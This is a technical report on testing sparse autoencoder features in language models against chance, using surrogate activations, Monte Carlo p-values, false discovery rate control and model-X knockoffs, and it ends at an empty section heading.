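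To measure hedging in Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to each trained SAE and continued training. They also trained an unextended copy on the same text for comparison. If the old latents had partly represented features that the new latents now represent, the old latents' directions should shift along the new latents' directions. One new latent responded to links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the largest component along this new latent's direction responded to "rel", an attribute used in such links.

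Hedging was severe in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer and much milder in larger ones, but it was still above zero at 65,536. Chanin and colleagues subtracted the shift towards random directions, but new latents probably lie in the directions where activations vary most. Some of the shift that remains at 65,536 may therefore be ordinary movement within those directions rather than hedging.

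Widening the dictionary causes other problems. A general latent in a small SAE can split into several narrower ones in a large SAE. In a related failure called absorption, the general latent remains but doesn't fire on some inputs it should cover. For example, a latent for American cities might not fire on Detroit because a Detroit latent fires instead.

Representing "American city" and "Detroit" separately takes two active latents, but a single latent that points along the sum of both directions can represent them together, so sparsity favors the combined latent. If the two directions are at right angles and equally strong, that latent has a cosine of 0.71 with the true Detroit direction. It would fail the 0.8 test even though it fires exactly where the Detroit feature is active.

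Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption because their small groups of latents have to reconstruct the activation without the more specific latents. But each small group is in effect a narrow SAE, so it hedges more. Chanin and colleagues got better results on several measures by giving the smaller groups less weight in training, though no single weighting eliminates both absorption and hedging for every feature.

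### The same mistakes in factor analysis

Keeping too few factors forces the remaining ones to account for correlations that belong to the omitted ones, and hedging is the equivalent problem for SAE latents. The effects of keeping too many are also partly similar. One or two surplus components did little damage in Fava and Velicer's work. In the SAE experiments, a moderately high L0 left many latents intact, and Conjecture's oversized dictionaries still found the planted features.

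This suggests erring on the high side with L0. Erring high is riskier for dictionary size, because Conjecture's toy data had no hierarchy of parent and child features, which absorption requires. An SAE user also has to choose L0 and dictionary size together, whereas a factor analyst chooses only the number of factors. The two choices interact, as Conjecture found when larger dictionaries needed stronger sparsity penalties.

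Adding a latent to an SAE and training further changes the latents that were already there, so the user can't choose a generous size and discard the surplus afterwards. Hotelling's principal components don't have this problem, because the first component is the same whether the analyst keeps one or four.

### What planted features leave open

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark as a lower bound, because a design that fails when every feature is a straight direction has little hope on a real model. This argument holds only if the synthetic task is easier in every way that matters, and the task with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions is harder in one way, because its features are so crowded. A typical feature there has a neighbour at a cosine of about 0.35. Random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions would be that crowded only if there were more than 10⁶⁰ of them. Korznikov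 and colleagues argue that a more realistic setting would only be harder, because their features were independent. Correlations would make the task harder, but a realistic setting would also have more dimensions, which would make it easier.

SynthSAEBench is more plausible on this count. Its typical nearest neighbour is at 0.15, close to the roughly 0.13 that a billion random features would have in Gemma. It also reproduces several patterns seen in language models, such as the strong probing scores and weak reconstruction of Matryoshka SAEs. However, the figure of a billion is a guess, as are the strength of the correlations and the depth of the feature hierarchies. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows how to set these values, and that real networks may have kinds of structure they haven't thought to include.

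Recovering planted features doesn't guarantee better results on a real model. TopK recovered them almost perfectly but had no clear lead over partly random baselines on Gemma. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that its advantage on planted features was an artefact of the simplified setup. They may be right, but TopK could also be finding better directions on Gemma that the scores don't measure.

The most basic assumption is that there is a list of features to recover. Some concepts may not be single directions. For instance, language models appear to represent the days of the week as points around a circle, which takes two dimensions. An SAE would still return latents for the circle, perhaps one for each arc, but researchers could not score them as right or wrong without first deciding what the true feature was.

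## Can parallel analysis be carried over to learned dictionaries?

Tests with planted features measure how much an SAE finds when there are features to find, while parallel analysis covers the case where there are none. The equivalent test for SAEs would be to train one on artificial activations that resemble a network's real ones but contain no features, and see how well it scores. No published study appears to have done this for a language model while keeping the correlations between activation entries, so the procedure below is this report's own, based on Horn's method and similar tests in neuroscience.

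### The procedure

Artificial data that imitate an observed dataset under a stated model are known as surrogates.

1. Collect activations from one layer, set some texts aside, and train an SAE on the rest. Compute a statistic on the texts set aside, such as explained variance at a chosen L0.
2. Measure the properties that the surrogates should keep, such as the means and covariances of the entries, and generate as many surrogate activations as there were real ones.
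3. Train a new SAE on the surrogates with the same design, dictionary size, L0 and number of steps. Compute the same statistic on fresh surrogates.
4. Repeat both trainings with several seeds.
5. Compare the scores. The gap between them is the part that the kept properties do not explain.

Korznikov and colleagues report that each SAE for Gemma-2-2B took 12 hours, so three real and three surrogate runs would take 72 hours on one GPU.

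The comparison is fair only at equal L0. A TopK SAE guarantees this, but an SAE with a sparsity penalty will reach a different L0 on each dataset, so the analyst has to try many penalties and compare results across the whole range of L0. Heap and colleagues did this in the closest published attempt, which compared toy data and GloVe word vectors against normally distributed noise. Their noise did not reproduce the correlations between the vectors' entries, so those correlations may explain some of the small advantage they found for word vectors.

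Both scores also have to use the same formula for explained variance. The interpretability researcher stefanhex points out in *stefanhex's shortform* that two are in use. One divides the total squared error by the total variance. The other computes this ratio for each token and then averages, which gives more weight to tokens near the mean. Surrogates can differ from real activations in how many tokens lie near the mean, so mixing the formulas could create or hide a gap between the scores.

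### What each surrogate keeps

The simplest way to make surrogate data is to shuffle each of the 2,304 entries separately across tokens, as in the permutation version of parallel analysis. *Assessing High-Order Links in Cardiovascular and Respiratory Networks* (2024) does this with physiological measurements. For activations, this baseline is too easy to beat, because any correlation between entries lets an SAE reconstruct the activations from fewer directions. The SAE would therefore reconstruct the real data better than the shuffled data even if the real data contained only structure that principal component analysis could find.

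The result also depends on the choice of axes. Suppose activations have two entries and take four values equally often: (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). An SAE with four latents, one active at a time, reconstructs them perfectly. Shuffling each entry separately makes a quarter of the points (0, 0) and gives another quarter two nonzero entries, as in (1, 1). The best SAE of the same size then explains only 85 per cent of the variance.

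Turning the axes by 45 degrees changes the four points' coordinates to (±0.71, ±0.71), with every combination of signs equally common. These entries are independent, so shuffling them does not change their distribution, and the surrogate also scores 100 per cent. The data therefore fail the test in these axes, although they passed it in the original ones.

A Gaussian surrogate avoids this problem. If **μ** is the mean of the real activations and Σ their covariance matrix, each surrogate activation is

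$$\tilde{\mathbf{x}} = \boldsymbol{\mu} + \Sigma^{1/2}\mathbf{g},$$

where **g** is a list of independent draws from a standard normal distribution. For the four points, this gives the same round cloud whichever axes the analyst uses, and the best SAE explains 82 per cent of its variance.

Gaussian surrogates have the same eigenvalues as the real activations, apart from sampling error, so comparing eigenvalues, as Horn did, cannot distinguish the two. The analyst needs a statistic that responds to something other than covariances. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gives an example of a statistic that cannot detect the error it is supposed to catch. Linear CKA, a score for comparing the activations of two networks, does not depend on any proposed mapping between them, so it stays the same when the mapping is scrambled with a random rotation. A rule under which a high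 CKA was enough for acceptance let through 12 of 20 false mappings between Pythia activations.

An SAE can also do better on real activations than on Gaussian surrogates simply because a few tokens have extreme values. Suppose one token in 500 has a value of 100 along some direction, while the others vary along it with a variance of 1. The rare spikes add about 20 to the variance. A Gaussian surrogate spreads that variance over all tokens, giving a standard deviation of about 4.6 along the direction. The SAE trained on surrogates therefore needs a latent for this direction on most tokens, while the SAE trained on real activations needs one mainly on the spikes.

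Shuffling along principal components handles this case. The analyst converts each activation into its scores on the components, shuffles each component's scores across tokens, and converts the result back. Scores on different components are already uncorrelated, so the covariances hardly change, and the spikes remain if they lie along one component. But a genuine feature along a single component also remains, so the SAE gets no credit for finding it. Components with nearly equal variances also have poorly defined directions, and the choice of axes among them matters again.

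| Surrogate | Keeps | A gap is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Each entry shuffled | The distribution of each entry | Any dependence between entries, including plain correlation |
| Gaussian | Means and covariances | Anything that means and covariances leave out, including rare spikes |
| Shuffled along principal components | Means, covariances and the distribution along each component | Dependence between components that correlations miss |

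Changing the baseline can change a conclusion. Daniel (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, pushed activations in various directions and measured how much the model's output changed. Earlier baselines had included the original activation in the direction of the push. After Daniel corrected this, an earlier finding that an SAE's reconstruction errors cause abnormally large changes in the output looked less extreme.

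### Precedents in neuroscience

Elsayed and Cunningham published a very similar test in 2017 for recordings of many neurons at once. *Neural ensemble dynamics in dorsal motor cortex during speech* explains the worry behind it, which is that in data with so many dimensions, an experimenter may find almost any pattern by chance, such as activity that seems to rotate in a plane. The test compares the recordings with surrogate data that match them in their means and in their correlations across time, neurons and experimental conditions. A pattern counts as something new only if it is stronger in the recordings than in the surrogates.

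*Network dynamics underlying OFF responses in the auditory cortex* sets out the mathematics for drawing surrogates from the maximum-entropy distribution, which has the least additional structure among those with the required means and covariances. If only the mean and covariances of a single activation are required, that distribution is normal, so the Gaussian surrogate is a special case. The study used three increasingly strict surrogates: the first preserved covariances across time, the second also preserved those across neurons, and the third also preserved those across stimuli. Language model activations have a similar arrangement, with position in the text, activation entry and text in place of time, neuron and stimulus.

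*Using Information Geometry to Characterize Higher-Order Interactions in EEG* (2025) also used both a weak and a strict surrogate. The weak one was white noise, and the strict one kept each signal's range of values and mix of frequencies but scrambled the timing. Anyone testing an SAE could likewise report all three surrogates in the table, since the differences between their scores would show how much each preserved property contributes.

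The surrogates in *Spatially Masked Regression Reveals Local and Distributed Predictability in Electrophysiological Recordings* (2026) include a block-shuffled one, which keeps the short-term dependence in brain signals. An SAE reconstructs each token separately, so token order doesn't affect average explained variance, and the surrogates don't need to preserve it. Block shuffling would be necessary for a statistic that tracks latents through a text, such as how long they stay active.

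*Constrained surrogates for arbitrary families of continuous probability distributions* (2026) distinguishes typical surrogates from constrained ones. Typical surrogates are drawn at random from a model fitted to the data, so refitting the model to a surrogate gives slightly different parameters. Constrained surrogates reproduce the fitted parameters exactly, which makes exact tests possible for any statistic and any sample size. The Gaussian surrogate is typical, so its covariances differ slightly from the real ones. The difference would be tiny with half a billion tokens, but it could matter with a few thousand word vectors.

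### Latents have no rank

Horn's rank-by-rank comparison works because principal components have a fixed order, they stay the same when the analyst extracts more of them, and the data determine their directions unless two eigenvalues are equal.

The latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) have no fixed order, since renumbering them leaves the SAE's output unchanged. Adding more latents also changes the existing ones, and *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) found many latents that appear with one seed and not with others. The 50th latent of the real SAE therefore has no counterpart in the surrogate SAE.

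An analyst could sort both sets of latents, for instance by how much variance each explains, and compare them rank by rank. This is a legitimate way to compare two distributions, but it wouldn't determine which latents to keep. The second eigenvalue is the most variance any direction can capture once the first component is removed, whereas the score of the second-ranked latent depends on how the dictionary divides variance among many overlapping latents. If a common latent splits into two narrower ones, the scores at the top of the list fall and those further down rise, even though the activations are the same.

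Matryoshka SAEs restore a partial ordering, because their groups of latents are nested. The analyst could compare how much each successive group adds to what is explained in real and surrogate activations, and stop when a group adds no more on the real ones. But Shi and colleagues describe the nesting as a hierarchy that the researcher imposes, so the stopping point would depend partly on the chosen group sizes. Harshman and Reddon's objection would also apply, because if the early groups explain more of the real activations than of the surrogates, less of the real activations is left for later groups to explain.

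Parallel analysis also gives the number of factors to keep, and SAEs offer no obvious equivalent. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) plotted reconstruction against sparsity and found a smooth curve, without the bend that analysts look for in a scree test. The paper took this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to split activations into sparse parts.

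Counting the latents that ever fire does not help if the count grows with the size of the dictionary. Shi and colleagues report that it did for transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input. In the same comparison, a method that splits up the network's weights kept between 6,500 and 7,000 working parts even as the number available varied eightfold. A stable number like that would be a much better candidate for a natural count.

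### Half a billion tokens

Horn designed parallel analysis to correct for sampling error, and large samples of activations have very little. With 2,304 entries and 500 million tokens, the Marchenko–Pastur limit for noise eigenvalues is 1.004. Dependence between tokens of the same text makes little difference. Even if each of Korznikov and colleagues' 512-token stretches counted as one sample, there would be nearly a million samples, and the limit would rise only to 1.10. Parallel analysis of the activations' correlation matrix would therefore barely differ from Kaiser's rule.

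Departures from a normal distribution are harder to detect than correlations, but the sample is probably large enough for both. *Learning from higher-order statistics, efficiently* (2023) studied data that differ from normal noise only in fourth-order and higher statistics. To distinguish such data from noise reliably, practical algorithms need a number of samples that grows with the square of the number of dimensions. For 2,304 dimensions, the square is 5.3 million, about a hundredth of the available tokens, although the result leaves out a constant factor.

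Real activations will almost certainly differ from a normal distribution in some way, so a significance test against Gaussian surrogates would nearly always come out positive. In Korznikov and colleagues' experiments, the explained variance of fully trained SAEs had a standard deviation of about 0.001 across seeds. If surrogates varied as little, a gap of 0.01 would be highly significant but mean almost nothing for interpretability. The analyst should report the size of the gap and how much variance the surrogate SAE left unexplained. For example, a rise in explained variance from 0.70 to 0.85 would halve the unexplained variance.

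Significance also depended on the amount of data in a neuroscience study. *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* used 1,000 surrogate datasets and found significant rotation in a population of neurons. The rotation was no longer significant when the researchers used only as many neurons as there were muscle signals. They therefore equalised the number of signals and compared the strength of the dynamics directly. Comparing strength directly is also more practical for SAEs, since training 1,000 of them at 12 hours each would take one processor about 500 days.

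### The best of many directions

The size of the dictionary creates a different problem, which more tokens do not reduce. Take a random vector in 2,304 dimensions, with no direction more likely than any other. A direction fixed in advance captures on average 1/2304 of its squared length, or 0.04 per cent. An SAE can choose from its whole dictionary. In *n* dimensions, the chance that a random direction has a cosine above *t* with the vector is at most e^(−*nt*²/2), so among *M* directions the expected number above *t* drops to 1 by

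$$t^2 = \frac{2\ln M}{n}.$$

With 73,728 directions, this bound is 0.97 per cent. The best direction typically captures slightly less, about 0.8 per cent, which is about 19 times as much as a fixed direction captures.

The advantage remains large when many latents are active. Suppose the SAE picks the *k* directions with the highest cosines and sums them, weighting each by its cosine. If *s* is the sum of the squared cosines, the total captures a share of about *s*/(1 + *s*), because the directions' components perpendicular to the vector add error. For *k* = 160, *s* is 0.69 and the share is 41 per cent.

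| Active directions | Share captured if fixed in advance | Share captured if chosen from 73,728 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04% | 0.8% |
| 80 | 3.5% | 28% |
| 160 | 6.9% | 41% |
| 320 | 13.9% | 55% |

These figures hold for any vector if the directions are random, evenly spread and independent of it, so they should roughly apply to real activations too. At an L0 of 160, Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs with frozen, evenly drawn decoders explained 40 to 46 per cent of the variance on two layers of Gemma-2-2B. The match with the calculated figures is partly luck, because a trained encoder can use a better rule than the one in the calculation. Still, an SAE can score this high even when the activations have no structure.

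The range was 54 to 58 per cent with covariance-matched directions and 85 to 89 per cent with full training. The last 30 points or so come from learning the directions, but an SAE trained on Gaussian surrogates could also learn useful directions, such as the principal components. Only the surrogate test would distinguish that kind of learning from the discovery of sparse structure.

Horn's method automatically accounts for the search over directions, because the largest eigenvalue from random data is already the best result over all possible directions. The SAE version does so only if the analyst repeats the entire training on surrogate data. Comparing a latent with a single random direction does not account for the search.

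A comparison with principal components can also fail to account for an SAE's freedom to choose different latents for each activation. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) reports an SAE with 8,192 latents, 32 of them active at a time, that left 3.2 per cent of the variance unexplained. Principal component analysis with 32 components left 24.2 per cent. The paper calls this a fair comparison because both codes are equally sparse. But principal component analysis uses the same 32 components for every activation, while the SAE selects 32 from its 8,192 latents each time.

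On Gaussian surrogates, the 32 components would still leave an error of 24.2 per cent. An SAE could match that by giving each component two latents, one for positive scores and one for negative, which would use only 64 of its 8,192 latents. The remaining latents could reduce the error further. Some of the SAE's advantage would therefore probably appear in data without any features, and nobody has measured how much.

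Clustering raises the same question. Stefanhex used k-means clustering to replace each activation with the centre of its cluster, as if only one latent could be active. This explained 72 to 87 per cent of the variance, about as much as simple SAEs but less than better ones. Stefanhex did not consider this evidence for or against SAEs. Thousands of clusters could explain only a few per cent of the variance in noise spread equally over 512 dimensions, so the activations are clearly far from such noise. But if a few directions hold most of the variance, cluster centres spread along those directions would explain much of it without any sparse features. Clustering Gaussian surrogates would show whether this accounts for the result.

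### Statistics that still work

A statistic for this test has to describe the dictionary as a whole and not depend on how its latents are numbered. It also has to be defined for activations that come from no text, which rules out auto-interpretability, probing and causal editing in their usual form. A surrogate activation has no passage to describe and no label to predict. Pairing surrogates with random tokens would produce scores near chance, and an SAE that only recognised words would score higher.

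The analyst can avoid this problem by training an SAE on surrogates and then running it on real activations. Its latents would fire on real text, but its encoder and decoder would have learned only from the properties that the surrogates keep. If the surrogates keep only the covariances, for instance, its scores on probing or auto-interpretability would show how well an SAE can do by learning from covariances alone. This baseline would restrict learning more than one with a frozen decoder, where the encoder still trains on real activations.

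Explained variance at equal L0 and the L0 needed to reach a given explained variance both meet the two conditions directly. The spread of firing frequencies across latents would also work, because it doesn't depend on which latent is which.

Geometric statistics are another possibility. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) found that latents which fire together point in similar directions, far more than they would if the dictionary's geometry were random. It also found that the variance of the decoder directions is concentrated along some axes, following a power law. Both patterns might appear in an SAE trained on Gaussian surrogates, because latents with similar directions tend to fire on the same activations, and a dictionary fitted to data with uneven variance will probably have uneven variance itself. Such an SAE would therefore be a fairer baseline than random geometry.

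### What a pass would certify

If an SAE reconstructs real activations much better than it does either Gaussian surrogates or surrogates shuffled along principal components, the activations have joint structure that suits a sparse code and that correlations don't capture. This comparison tests the activations as a whole, so it doesn't show whether a particular latent is real. To test individual latents, *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) uses knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the latents, instead of surrogate activations.

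The network may not have learned this structure. An untrained network would probably pass the test too, because words recur. At the input, Pythia's activations are only about 50,000 fixed points, one per token, whereas a Gaussian surrogate never repeats a point.

A stricter surrogate could include this known structure, just as revised parallel analysis includes the factors already accepted. The analyst would keep each token's average activation and replace only the deviations from it with Gaussian noise of the same covariance. A gap would then have to come from something other than token identity, such as context. The averages would be unreliable for rare tokens, so the analyst might have to leave those tokens out.

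The network may not use the structure an SAE finds. Reconstruction rewards an SAE for all the variance it explains, including variance that has little effect on the network's output. Shi and colleagues describe a high-variance direction whose value at any token after the first could be replaced with its value from a different input, with hardly any change in the model's output. SAEs trained to preserve the model's output devoted fewer latents to that direction than ordinary SAEs did.

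*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* tested how well passing a comparison with random features indicates that a feature is meaningful. Its acceptance rule required a latent to fire far more often than usual before a particular next token. The rule rejected all 16 artificial features, including random directions and scrambled latents. The researchers then removed strongly accepted latents from the model one at a time. In 45 per cent of cases, the model got worse specifically at predicting the associated token, compared with 0.5 per cent for control latents that were about as active. Acceptance was therefore clearly related to a latent's effect on predictions, but more than half of the accepted latents tested showed no such specific effect, although the removal test may have missed some weaker ones.

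## How is a feature tested against chance when there are tens of thousands of them?

A random baseline gives a researcher null scores to compare with a feature's real score, but it doesn't set how large the gap must be. For a single feature, it is enough to count the null scores that match or beat the real one and accept the feature if they make up no more than 5 per cent of the total. In a dictionary of 73,728 meaningless latents, the same test would accept about 3,700 by chance.

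### The Monte Carlo p-value

Suppose that a researcher scores a trained network and *B* randomised copies of it by the same method, and that *b* of the copies score at least as high as the trained network. The Monte Carlo p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + b}{1 + B}.$$

If training made no difference to the score, the trained network would be like one more random copy. With *B* random copies, its score would be equally likely to take any rank among the *B* + 1 scores. With 19 copies, it would rank first one time in 20, and only ranking first gives a p-value of 0.05. The same reasoning works for any *B*, so a test with few copies is still valid, but it can't produce a p-value below 1/(*B* + 1). Three surrogate SAEs can't give a p-value below 0.25. Nineteen can reach 0.05, and at 12 hours each they would take nine and a half days on one processor.

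Phipson and Smyth (2010) show in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* that taking as the p-value *b*/*B*, the share of null scores that reach the real one, produces too many false positives, because it treats an estimate as if it were exact. With 20 null draws, *b*/*B* is at most 0.05 when *b* is 0 or 1, which happens by chance two times in 21, or 9.5 per cent of the time.

The mistake does more harm when there are many tests. Phipson and Smyth consider 30,000 genes with 1,000 permutations each. Even if no gene has an effect, about 30 will score higher than all their permutations and get a p-value of exactly 0. No later correction can remove them, because zero multiplied by anything is zero. With 73,728 latents and the same number of permutations, about 74 would get a p-value of 0 by chance.

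### Randomised copies of BERT

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this test to linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a property of the text from a layer's activations. The researchers trained probes to predict the sentiment of 1,000 sentences from film reviews, using activations from BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing. But the researchers also trained the same probes on 100 randomly reinitialised copies of BERT, and no layer of the trained model was distinguishable from the copies.

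A likely reason is that words such as "wonderful" and "awful" reveal the sentiment, and a random network still gives each word its own consistent vector. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. The trained model's advantage over the copies grew in the later layers, and a larger sample might have made that advantage significant.

The researchers also trained probes to identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, in 500 sentences. Only the probes on BERT's middle layers did better than those on the random copies, and by much less than they beat a baseline that always gives the most common answer. The other layers may hold a lot of information about parts of speech, but much of it is already available from the words themselves.

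In a third test, probes on Pythia-160M predicted the latitude and longitude of named places. This time the random copies kept the trained embeddings, which alone explained about 45 per cent of the variance in location and still explained about 38 per cent after passing through random layers. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the end of the network the gap was about 25 times the standard deviation of the random scores. With 100 copies, the p-value still can't be lower than 0.0099. That ratio of 25 mostly reflects how little the random copies' scores vary, so readers also need the gap in explained variance to judge whether it matters.

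### From twelve layers to 73,728 latents

The paper takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analyses found places in its brain that seemed to respond. The researchers had tested many small volumes of brain without correcting for the number of tests, a common practice at the time.

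The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the cut-off by the number of tests. The chance of at least one false positive can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, so the correction keeps that chance to at most 5 per cent even if the tests are related. Testing each of BERT's twelve layers lowers the cut-off to about 0.0042. A p-value that low requires at least 239 random copies, so with 100 copies the middle layers' result on parts of speech could not meet the corrected cut-off, however large the gap.

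For 73,728 latents the cut-off is 0.00000068, so the researcher needs about 1.5 million null draws. If every draw meant training an SAE for 12 hours, one processor would take about 2,000 years. Shuffling labels takes far less computation. To test which latents are related to sentiment, for example, the researcher can store the latents' values once and reorder only the labels.

Parallel analysis never had to work at this scale. Horn's example had only 65 measures. The analyst checks eigenvalues from largest to smallest and stops at the first that fails, so the 95th-percentile version has the same 5 per cent chance of finding a factor in pure noise however many variables there are. Latents have no such order, so each one tested is a separate chance to mistake noise for a feature.

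### The largest score in each shuffle

A researcher can avoid the 1.5 million draws by recording only the highest score that any latent reaches in each shuffle. To get a latent's corrected p-value, the researcher counts the shuffles whose highest score is at least as high as the latent's own, adds one, and divides by the total number of shuffles plus one. If no latent is related to the labels, the highest real score comes from the same distribution as the highest scores in the shuffles, and 19 shuffles are enough to reach a p-value of 0.05.

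Every latent has to be scored against the same reordered labels, which preserves the correlations between latents. If 50 latents are near-duplicates, their scores rise and fall together, and the highest is about what one of them would produce alone, whereas Bonferroni would count them as 50 separate tests. The scores also need a common scale. Otherwise a few latents with erratic scores, such as those that fire on only three passages, will set the threshold for all the others.

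When the sample is large, even a weak correlation can pass either correction. With 4,096 labelled sentences, the Bonferroni cut-off for 73,728 latents is a correlation of about 0.08, and with a million independent examples it would be 0.005.

In *Exploratory Causal Inference in SAEnce*, Mencattini, Cadei and Locatello (2025) use an SAE to discover what a treatment changed in a randomised experiment, for instance in videos of ants, by testing every latent for a difference between the treated and untreated groups. Latents are seldom perfectly separate, so many respond slightly to whatever the treatment changed. They prove that as the sample grows, all of these latents eventually become significant, with or without a Bonferroni correction. In their illustration, one latent shows the whole effect and each of the others shows 1 per cent of it. If the whole effect is one standard deviation, about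 a million observations would be enough for a typical latent among the others to pass the correction for 73,728 tests.

Their remedy resembles deflation in factor analysis. The researcher accepts the latent with the largest significant effect, removes what it explains from the remaining comparisons, and tests the others again, repeating these steps until no remaining latent is significant.

### Tolerating some false discoveries

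Both corrections limit the chance of making even one mistake, which is more than a researcher needs when looking for hundreds of useful latents. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false positives among the latents on the final list. Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published the standard way to control it in 1995. The researcher sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest *k* for which

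$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{kq}{m},$$

and keeps the first *k* latents, where *q* is the share of false discoveries to tolerate. For example, a cut-off of 0.001 would admit about 74 of 73,728 unrelated latents by chance. If 1,000 latents pass it, about 7.4 per cent of the list is probably false, which is acceptable when *q* is 10 per cent.

This needs far fewer null draws. If 1,000 latents are related strongly enough to beat every shuffle, 737 shuffles are enough to select them.

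The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of dependence. A version that allows any dependence divides *q* by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*m*, which is about 11.8 for 73,728 latents, so a target of 10 per cent becomes 0.85 per cent. The false discovery rate is also an average over many repetitions of the study. Candès, Fan and colleagues (2016), in *Panning for Gold*, warn that when tests are correlated, the procedure may often make no false discoveries and occasionally produce a list in which their share is far above the target.

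Their more basic objection is that testing variables one at a time doesn't show whether each variable adds anything to the others. A latent that fires on the word "film" may correlate with positive reviews only because people who write "film" also tend to write "masterpiece", which has its own latent. A test of the "film" latent alone will correctly find that correlation, even if the latent adds no information beyond the "masterpiece" latent.

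### How knockoffs work

Knockoffs are artificial variables that serve as controls for the real ones. Barber and Candès (2014) introduced them for linear regression in *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs*. Candès and colleagues extended the idea with model-X knockoffs, which allow any relationship between the variables and the label, provided the researcher knows the joint distribution of the variables. Applying model-X knockoffs to latents takes four steps.

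1. Build a knockoff for every latent without looking at the labels. It has to relate to all the other latents exactly as the original does, so that swapping any set of latents with their knockoffs leaves the joint distribution unchanged.
2. Fit one model that predicts the label from the latents and knockoffs together. Let *W*ⱼ be the size of latent *j*'s coefficient minus the size of its knockoff's coefficient.
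3. For a possible cut-off *t*, count the latents with *W*ⱼ ≥ *t* and those with *W*ⱼ ≤ −*t*. If a latent tells us nothing about the label beyond what the others do, it and its knockoff are interchangeable, and *W*ⱼ is as likely to be −0.3 as 0.3. The number of latents at or below −*t* is therefore an estimate of the number of false positives at or above *t*.
4. Find the smallest *t* that satisfies the following condition, and select every latent with *W*ⱼ ≥ *t*.

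$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q$$

This rule, called knockoff+, keeps the false discovery rate at or below *q* for any sample size. It needs only one set of knockoffs and no p-values. At a target of 10 per cent, the rule selects either no latents or at least ten, because the numerator is at least 1.

Shuffled copies are a poor substitute for knockoffs. Barber and Candès simulated 300 observations of 100 variables, with a correlation of 0.3 between every pair. Only 30 of the variables affected the outcome. As controls they used copies with their rows shuffled together, which kept the correlations among the copies. With a target of 20 per cent, the false discovery rate was 45.6 per cent, compared with 12.3 per cent for knockoffs. An irrelevant variable looked useful because it correlated with the 30 that mattered, while its shuffled copy correlated with none of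 them. Harshman and Reddon's objection to parallel analysis applies to these controls too.

### 129 latents for sentiment

In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Tsogt-Ochir Enkhbayar applied model-X knockoffs to latents from an SAE for layer 3 of Pythia-70M. Enkhbayar kept the 512 of its 32,768 latents with the highest average activation on 4,096 labelled sentences from film reviews, and used logistic regression to predict whether each sentence was positive. With *q* set to 10 per cent, the threshold was 0.158 and the method selected 129 latents.

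At most 11 latents scored −0.158 or less, because the threshold required (1 + *n*)/129 to be at most 0.1, where *n* is the number of such latents. The estimated share of false discoveries was therefore at most 12/129, or 9.3 per cent.

Enkhbayar concludes that about a quarter of the 512 latents carry real information about sentiment, that the rest are noise or spurious correlations, and that at most 10 per cent of the 129 discoveries are false. But the method limits only the average proportion of false discoveries, and the proportion in a particular list can be higher. Even the limit on the average depends on the knockoffs matching the latents' distribution, and Enkhbayar drew them from a normal distribution with the latents' means and covariances. Enkhbayar writes in the introduction that the guarantee doesn't require normality, but correctly states in the abstract that it relies on a Gaussian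 model.

SAE latents are far from normally distributed. They are never negative, and one of the selected latents is zero on about 95 per cent of the sentences. A Gaussian knockoff is often negative and almost never exactly zero, so it is not interchangeable with the original, which the proof requires it to be.

It is unclear how much this matters in practice. In one simulation in *Knockoffs for the mass* (2018), knockoffs from a single Gaussian gave a false discovery rate of 56 per cent on data that were not Gaussian, while knockoffs from a suitable model gave 18 per cent. *Rejoinder* (2019), a reply in a discussion of knockoffs for genetic data, reports that they are usually quite robust, because controlling the false discovery rate requires much less than full interchangeability. *Asymptotic FDR Control with Model-X Knockoffs* (2025) proves that imperfect knockoffs can still control the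 rate in large samples under certain conditions. A researcher could check whether knockoffs control the rate for an SAE by keeping the real latents, generating artificial labels from a known few of them, and counting how many of the selected latents are not among those few.

Even with perfect knockoffs, selecting a latent would show only that it helps predict sentiment in these sentences when the other 511 are known, not that it is real in some general sense or that the model uses it. In an example from *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026), Gemma-2-9B completes a sentence about the language people speak in Turkey. A statistical method with a Benjamini–Hochberg correction selected 39 latents. Switching off the top-ranked latent hardly changed the probability of "Turkish", but switching off the 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403.

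The claim about noise is the least justified. A latent for legal terms or computer code should fail a test for sentiment, but that doesn't make it noise. Some latents that do represent sentiment should fail too, because knockoffs count a latent as unrelated to the outcome if it adds no information once the others are known. Two latents that carry the same information therefore both count as unrelated. Candès and colleagues give the example of three variables where one is the difference between the other two. All three count as unrelated, even if together they determine the outcome. Exact redundancy is rare, but SAEs often split one feature into several similar latents, and each may add too little for the test to detect.

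The method may have missed some related latents. In the published figures, 203 of the 383 unselected latents had positive scores and 180 had zero or negative scores, whereas unrelated latents should have positive and negative scores equally often. This is only weak evidence, because the surplus of positive scores is small enough to be due to chance.

Enkhbayar also reports that the selected latents' average score was 5.4 times the average absolute score of the unselected latents, and treats this as evidence of real signal. But selecting by score guarantees some separation. Even selecting the top quarter of normally distributed random numbers would give a ratio of about 2. The method relies on unrelated latents falling on either side of zero by chance, so some of them will always have clearly negative scores. Enkhbayar is therefore wrong to call the latents with the most negative scores "misleading".

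### When knockoffs find nothing

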